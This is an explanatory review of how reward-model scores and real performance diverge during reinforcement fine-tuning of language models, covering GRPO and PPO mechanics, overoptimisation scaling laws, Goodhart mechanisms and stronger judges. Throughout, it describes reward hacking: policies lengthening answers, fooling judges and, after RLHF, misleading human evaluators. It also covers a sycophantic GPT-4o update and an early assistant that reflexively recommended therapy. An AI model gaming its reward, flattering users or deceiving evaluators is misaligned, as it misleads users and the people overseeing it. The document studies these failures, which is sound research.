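# How reward-model judgement and policy performance move together and apart during reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

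## What is measured during a training run

Reinforcement fine-tuning comes after the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. A short program can score arithmetic, but no such program exists for advice, summaries or essays, so a second model, called the reward model, scores those. A reward model that is a language model and outputs its verdict as text is usually called a judge.

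The proxy reward is the score that the algorithm is designed to raise, so it nearly always goes up. Whether the answers improve has to be measured separately. This can be done with a gold reward, which is a more trusted score of the same answers that plays no part in training, or with a task score, such as the share of held-out problems the policy solves. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), holds that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the policy does in use. Researchers disagree about how close that correlation is and whether it lasts through a run.

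### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows the mechanics most plainly. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, sampling at random so that they differ. The reward model or checker gives each answer i a score rᵢ. The algorithm then turns the scores into advantages by comparing each answer with the rest of its group:

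Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer i receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To limit the update, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually its own starting point. The policy then generates new answers, and the process repeats. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy generated 64 answers to each question and was updated once per round of sampling.

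A group of four is enough to see the arithmetic.

| Scores of the four answers | Mean | Std | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.212 | +1.41, +0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the same amount to all four scores does not change the advantages, so a judge that overrates every answer equally does no harm at this step. Errors do harm when they change how answers to the same prompt compare. Suppose only one answer is right, as in the top row, and the checker wrongly passes another. The scores become 1, 1, 0, 0, and the update reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right one. If the checker instead rejects the right answer, all four scores are 0 and the prompt has no effect.

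That last case, in which all scores are equal, is common. Each score equals the mean, so each numerator is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers marked right or wrong will all get the same score with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For four answers, that is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rates at which the model Llama-3.1-8B solves them. At those rates, 59% of the problems would yield no learning signal with groups of four, 44% with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The share grows as the policy improves and more groups are all correct, so the learning signal weakens over a run even if the checker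 makes no mistakes. *DAPO* (2025) addresses this by sampling extra prompts and discarding groups with equal scores until the batch is full.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO, and many experiments on reward models use it. PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict the reward a partly written answer will receive, and computes the advantage against that prediction rather than against a group of answers. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and compute. PPO as usually applied to language models also reduces the reward at each token by the penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas GRPO puts that penalty in the training loss.

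### Where the scores come from

The classic reward model outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a component that maps a prompt x and an answer y to a score r(x, y). The training data are comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model links their choices to the scores:

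P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. A score difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. The formula uses only differences, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Before comparing curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

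A judge produces text, often with reasoning before the verdict. It can work pointwise, deciding whether one answer is right, or pairwise, choosing between two. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do both.

A rubric splits the judge's verdict into a written list of criteria. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge writes a rationale and a 0 or 1 for each criterion, and a weighted average combines these into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative weights for faults. Its reward is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical answer might have weights of 5 for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that names the cause and recommends the dangerous dose, but doesn't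 advise a visit, earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that judges which only read an answer can struggle to verify mechanical constraints even when the rubric spells them out, so it gives its judge tools to check them.

A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check. The checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, runs a program against unit tests, or passes a proof to proof-checking software. The reward is usually 1 or 0.

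### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Papers on whether "reward" tracks "performance" may be comparing quite different pairs of quantities.

Some studies follow a single run and compare the proxy reward of the policy's answers with the gold reward or task score of those same answers. They plot both scores against training progress. The two lines rise together while the proxy is a good guide, but a gap may open later. In the case Gao and colleagues measured, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy earns higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, so testing it on held-out prompts with the same reward model would not reveal the problem.

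Other studies compare reward models with one another. They plot each finished run as a dot, with the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark on the horizontal axis and the final score of the policy trained on that reward model on the vertical axis. If accuracy were all that mattered, the dots would lie along a rising line. How closely they do so varies widely between studies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and performance after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns the preferences of individual users, found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37 for three benchmarks when policies were trained with PPO. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models built on closely related base models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.4, forming a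 nearly flat row on the plot.

A third group of papers tests one model as both a solver and a judge. A plot of the results again has two lines against training steps, but both lines show the same model's accuracy, and the proxy reward does not appear. One such experiment tracked both abilities over 400 steps, but papers more often give only the scores before and after training. For example, the SPARK model, which starts from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, went from 49.1 to 58.8 on average across seven mathematics benchmarks and from 42.0 to 54.1 on judging benchmarks.

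Findings from one plot do not carry over to another. If experimenters stop each run before its peak, a scatter plot of reward models can be nearly flat even though performance in every run would have fallen steeply later. A model can also become more accurate at judging a fixed benchmark while becoming less accurate at judging its own newest answers, because the benchmark's answers stay fixed as the policy's change.

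### Steps and KL divergence

The simplest horizontal axis is the number of training steps, but a step moves the policy further when the learning rate is higher or the batch is larger. Many papers therefore plot Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, researchers sample answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats and is zero at the start. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training.

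Best-of-n sampling gives another sense of the scale. The unchanged policy generates n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

Gao and colleagues found that in PPO without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They draw their curves against √KL, which is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the curves look much like ones drawn against steps. There is also a theoretical reason to use the square root. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat divergence as a budget K. For a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, they prove that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of gold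 reward among answers, so the upper limit is a straight line when plotted against √KL.

KL divergence, however, is a poor way to compare optimisation across algorithms. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimisation. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score.

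### What stands in for real performance

Aouad and colleagues define the gold reward as unobserved. Every experiment uses a substitute for it, and each substitute is inaccurate in a different way.

Answer keys and unit tests require the fewest resources and are the hardest to dispute, but they cover only tasks with checkable results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates their errors into false positives, where the checker rewards an incorrect answer, and false negatives, where it rejects a correct one. This classification depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is sound reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and a key that holds only final answers cannot detect it. The errors also tend to be systematic rather than random, so a policy can learn them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) draws on earlier findings that rule-based checkers fail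 through brittle parsing of how an answer is written, while model-based judges are open to exploitation.

Human evaluators can assess almost anything, but they are expensive and differ in expertise, attention and values. Training the policy can also make their judgements less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged 42.9% of a model's question-answering outputs before RLHF and 58.5% after. On programming tasks, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training had made wrong answers more convincing. A rising human approval rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the policy was trained on a reward that imitates human approval.

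A larger reward model can replace human judges. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label the data for proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion, and Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion for proxies of up to 4 billion. This makes it practical to measure thousands of answers at every stage of a run, and it has produced the cleanest curves in the field. However, this method treats the large model's scores as the truth. If the large model favours long or confident answers, the proxies learn that bias from its labels, and the gap between the proxy's scores and the large model's scores will not include it.

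The remaining option is a panel of judges from different developers, on the theory that their mistakes cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 language-inference items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard statistical formula, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Plesner and colleagues average the scores of three frontier models to evaluate their trained policies, which reduces the dependence on any one model. But if those three are as correlated as Kohli's nine, the same formula makes them equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the three may share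 biases. They also had two human experts review 50 of one judge's gradings, and the experts found no errors, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small.

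## First view: optimising an imperfect reward model eventually lowers real performance

On this view, the proxy reward and real performance rise together at first, but performance falls if training keeps pushing the proxy up. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it gives some answers higher scores than they deserve. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score, and undeserved scores account for a growing share of the gain in proxy reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

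Supporters of this view often state it without conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that training for long enough under a flawed scoring system is bound to make answers worse even as their scores rise. In *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert says, "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." There is good evidence that performance declines, but how soon varies a great deal, and a decline that begins long after a normal run would have ended matters little in practice.

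### What human raters saw

The clearest early case is *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a range of policies with PPO to find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, varying the strength of the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval dropped below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. A policy about 250 nats from its starting point wrote long, poor and idiosyncratic summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post.

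Because people judged the answers, this evidence is more direct than most of what followed. But the points on the curve are separate runs with different penalties, so the curve shows the effect of optimisation strength, and only indirectly that of training time. The reward model was also an earlier version than the one used for the paper's main results.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 candidates. Human-judged quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by any of the reward models. Later experiments also found that quality peaks earlier with a worse proxy.

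Their larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs written by a supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs written by the policy after reinforcement learning. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell on the same two sets, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so at least part of the reward model's drop probably reflects pairs that anyone would find hard to tell apart, rather than lower reliability on the trained policy's outputs.

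In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other only for measurement, as a cheaper substitute for human ratings. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did.

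This is weaker evidence for the view than it may seem, because Bai and colleagues report a widening gap, and performance can keep improving while a gap widens. But the method can also miss real damage. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, and a bias common to both would raise both scores together, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training. The policy improved substantially, though by less than the reward model predicted, and much of the discrepancy came from differences between the training prompts and the crowdworkers' live conversations. Bai and colleagues thought the underlying problem was a lack of comparisons between very good answers, so they retrained the reward model about once a week on fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues later applied their own formula to this procedure.

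At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues separated the scores, they found that harmlessness had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while helpfulness was still well within the normal range. Training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which a single average score would have hidden.

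The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. According to Lambert, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the primary rewards. The updated model validated almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. It had done well on offline benchmarks and users in trials had preferred it, although expert testers had said it felt off. The episode shows that ordinary checks can miss a faulty proxy. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because it gives no reason to think that an earlier checkpoint of the same run would have been sound.

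### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Using a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, Gao and colleagues made enough measurements to fit a formula to the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in this design is usually much larger than the proxies, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

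The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, either with PPO without a KL penalty or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

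The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it is pulled down later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so there is no theory behind the logarithm. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right at the very start of a run, because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

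The location of the peak follows from the formula. The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

log d* = α/β − 1

At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak's height is βd*. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, then log d* = 1.5 and the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
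|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

On this curve, the gold reward is within 7% of its maximum anywhere between 9 and 36 nats, so a researcher who stops somewhat early or late loses little. But with much more training, the gold reward falls back to its starting level. This happens when log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Since d grows roughly in proportion to the number of PPO steps, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would be back where it began near step 2,700, and worse than the starting policy after that.

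None of this shows in the proxy reward, which Gao and colleagues found kept growing roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had also seen. Bai and colleagues suggest that when the policy changes slightly, the reward changes in proportion to that change, whereas KL divergence grows with the square of that change. The reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

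One example of the individual results behind the best-of-n averages is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

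So the gold model was wrong about the riddle too. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates the main limitation they name. The curves do not account for the gold model's own mistakes, so real performance could start to decline earlier than they show.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of α fit every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so modest changes in β move it a long way. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 shifts the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Bai and colleagues, whose largest reward models had 52 billion parameters, report that their policies typically stayed below 100 nats. With a good enough reward model,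 an ordinary run could therefore end before the decline begins, even if the formula holds.

More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold. Going over the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it considerably. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

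Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and had less to gain, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. This is somewhat surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a rule. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not extend to systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, which none of their policies could do.

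Many developers rely on the KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it raised the proxy reward a policy could reach at a given divergence and did not measurably improve gold reward. The policy moved along the same gold-reward curve but stopped sooner, so the penalty had the same effect as ending the run early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is particularly sensitive to their training settings, so it may not hold under others.

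### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods do not use a reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a reference model. The policy generates no answers during training. If overoptimisation came only from using a reward model to score increasingly unfamiliar answers, DPO should not overoptimise.

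Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the policy could move from the starting model. Their stand-in for real performance was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

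The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but not the logarithmic form in particular. Not every model followed this pattern. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

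*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts these results as further instances of the same phenomenon. Performance rises and then falls in both cases, but the cause may differ. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that leaves the policy under-constrained. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause. Experiments with rubric rewards, covered in a later section, also found a decline.

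### Why performance falls instead of levelling off

It is easy to see why an imperfect reward model overestimates how much a policy has improved, but harder to see why further training against it should make the policy worse than it was a thousand steps earlier. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on theoretical problems in building agents, follows Manheim and Garrabrant in separating several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Two of them bear on how real performance changes during training.

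In the regressional kind, the proxy is the true value plus unrelated noise. The essay's example is drafting basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, so the tallest candidates will be better than average, but they will usually be less good than their height suggests. Gao and colleagues give the formula for a gold reward X and an independent error Z with mean zero, both normally distributed:

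E[X | proxy score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the gold reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 0.25. The expected gold reward is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the proxy score. Answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 1.6, those with a score of 5 average 4, and those with a score of 10 average 8. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 2, but the gold reward keeps rising, so a policy trained on such a proxy would still improve at every step. Gao and colleagues observed the gold reward fall, so they concluded that either the noise in their proxies broke the assumptions of the formula or another mechanism was at work.

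They thought the extremal kind was mostly responsible. In this kind, optimisation moves the policy outside the range where the proxy and true quality are correlated. Answer length is the standard example. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and the training answers run from 50 to 150 words. Within that range quality rises from 1.75 to 3.75, and a reward model could reasonably fit the straight line 2L + 0.75. A policy trained on this score will lengthen its answers. True quality peaks at 4 when answers reach 200 words and falls to zero at 400 words, where the reward model gives a score of 8.75.

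The summarisation experiments partly support this explanation. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by making them shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. The overoptimised policy wrote noticeably long summaries. Gao and colleagues had no experiment that isolated the extremal mechanism in their own curves, but they point out that β shrinks as reward models grow, as one would expect if larger models extrapolate better.

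*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the other possibility, unusual noise, more exactly. It studies a measure equal to the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the harm is mild. If very large discrepancies are common enough to follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated where the measure is highest.

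Suppose one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw in the reward model that adds a bonus to the answer's score, and the bonuses vary enormously in size but are unrelated to quality. Among 10 candidates, the flaw will rarely occur, and the reward model picks a good answer. Among 10,000, about ten will trigger it, and the reward model picks the one with the largest bonus, which is about as good as an answer drawn at random. The quality of the chosen answer therefore rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, even though the error is pure noise.

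*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for policies under a KL penalty. When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and performing no better than it. A tight KL limit therefore does not guarantee real improvement. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

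They then examined two open reward models, built on language models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and on ordinary model-written text they were close to normally distributed. An automated search for extreme inputs to the larger model also found little to exploit. A policy that produced the search's best input 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from its start and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Gao and colleagues used different proxies, but the result makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation for the observed declines. But the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. The length example violates it too, because the reward model's error grows as quality falls. Selection by score can leave a policy worse than it started only when error depends on quality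 in this way, because independent noise can at worst return the policy to its starting quality.

### How much optimisation a given dataset supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their result extends the limit on gains at a given divergence so that it also takes in the number of comparisons M behind the reward model:

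gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

As before, σ is the spread of gold reward among answers and K is the divergence budget. The new quantity, p, is the chance that an answer in the dataset is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If that is K, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons, but if it is the data term, moving further cannot raise the limit.

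The proof treats the two terms separately. For the divergence term, a standard inequality relates averages under two distributions. The average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Aouad and colleagues let f be t times an answer's gold reward above the mean, for some positive number t. The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, and the rewards are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

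gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, and it gives σ√(2K).

The data term comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is only average. At best the policy picks the highest-reward answer of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer with average expected reward.

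With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is log 6,001, or 8.7. The gain cannot exceed 4.2σ, and a divergence budget above 8.7 nats does not raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 12%, to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the slow growth is not an artefact of a loose bound. They recommend that the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

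Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. On 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for each dataset size M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the √(log M) result. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M) over log M. The experiments firmly establish that the benefit of data grows roughly logarithmically, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

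The theory also matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. The counting argument covers answers that appear in the dataset, but the test prompts and their answers were all new. The proxies could judge them only by generalising, and p represents that generalisation only roughly.

The theorem supports the claim that gains run out, but it does not show that performance then declines. Once K passes the data term, the limit stays flat, and performance below it could also stay flat. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy for each answer is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so proxy and gold reward are equal on average at every divergence and neither falls. A decline requires a reward model that scores answers higher than its data justify, and the theorem does not establish how far trained reward models do this.

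The experiments also did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which gives each answer in a fixed pool a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Both methods reuse answers the starting policy had already written. Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates moves only about 8 nats from the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning can move much further and produce answers the starting policy would almost never give. Aouad and colleagues propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

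## Second view: a stronger judge keeps reward and performance together

The second view holds that proxy reward and real performance diverge because the judge is too weak for its task, so a better judge should delay or prevent the decline in performance. Its supporters build on results like those of Gao and colleagues, who found that with larger proxy reward models, the gold reward peaked later and at a higher level. Judge quality does seem to matter. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less thoroughly, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 policy–judge pairs.

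Postponement may be enough in practice, but prevention is a much stronger claim and needs better evidence.

### Larger reward models

The simplest way to strengthen a judge is to make it bigger. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on human and synthetic preference data. They then used each reward model, with the same recipe, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy that already reasoned well about mathematics and code.

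The main test was ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests on which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline. It also has a style-controlled score, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the best style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model did much better on the ordinary score than on the style-controlled one. The training curves show that it had raised its reward by writing longer answers, which explains the difference. Answer length stayed far more stable under the largest reward model.

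The small reward model also made training unstable. Wang and colleagues extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps by averaging the loss answer by answer and compressing rewards into the range from −1 to 1. The extra steps did not clearly help. The best checkpoint came at step 550 in a run that used only the first technique and at step 950 in one that used both. The later checkpoint scored higher on ordinary ArenaHard (50.8 against 48.7) but lower with style control (45.8 against 46.6) and lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (51.2% against 53.2%). With the largest reward model, training was stable without either technique.

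The mathematics results are more persuasive than the ArenaHard scores because they are graded against an answer key rather than by another language model. Training with the largest reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than training with the smallest, but this is a difference of about one problem because the competition has only 30. On code benchmarks, the size of the reward model changed results by less than 1%.

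A larger reward model still handles only a limited range of prompts. Wang and colleagues took their training prompts from the reward model's own dataset, because unfamiliar prompts often destabilised training or made it collapse. They also removed mathematics prompts, because keeping them in lowered AIME 2025 results by 2% in early experiments.

Changing the training algorithm can also bring the benefit of a larger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems. With a penalty on large gradients, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained the policy as well as a 4-billion-parameter judge did without the penalty, and in slightly less time (84 minutes against 88). A weak judge may therefore do less damage if the training algorithm limits how the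 policy can respond to it.

### A more accurate judge of the same rubric

A judge's size is only a rough guide to how often it is right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, varies accuracy more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge that applied the rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

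Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share of them, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. Because the measure leaves out credit the policy already had, it tracks what training is currently adding. It is also conservative, since a credit counts as valid if even one panel member accepts it.

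| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, medical runs | Peak of 0.293 at step 200, then 0.277 by step 450 | 0.319 at step 350, then nearly level |

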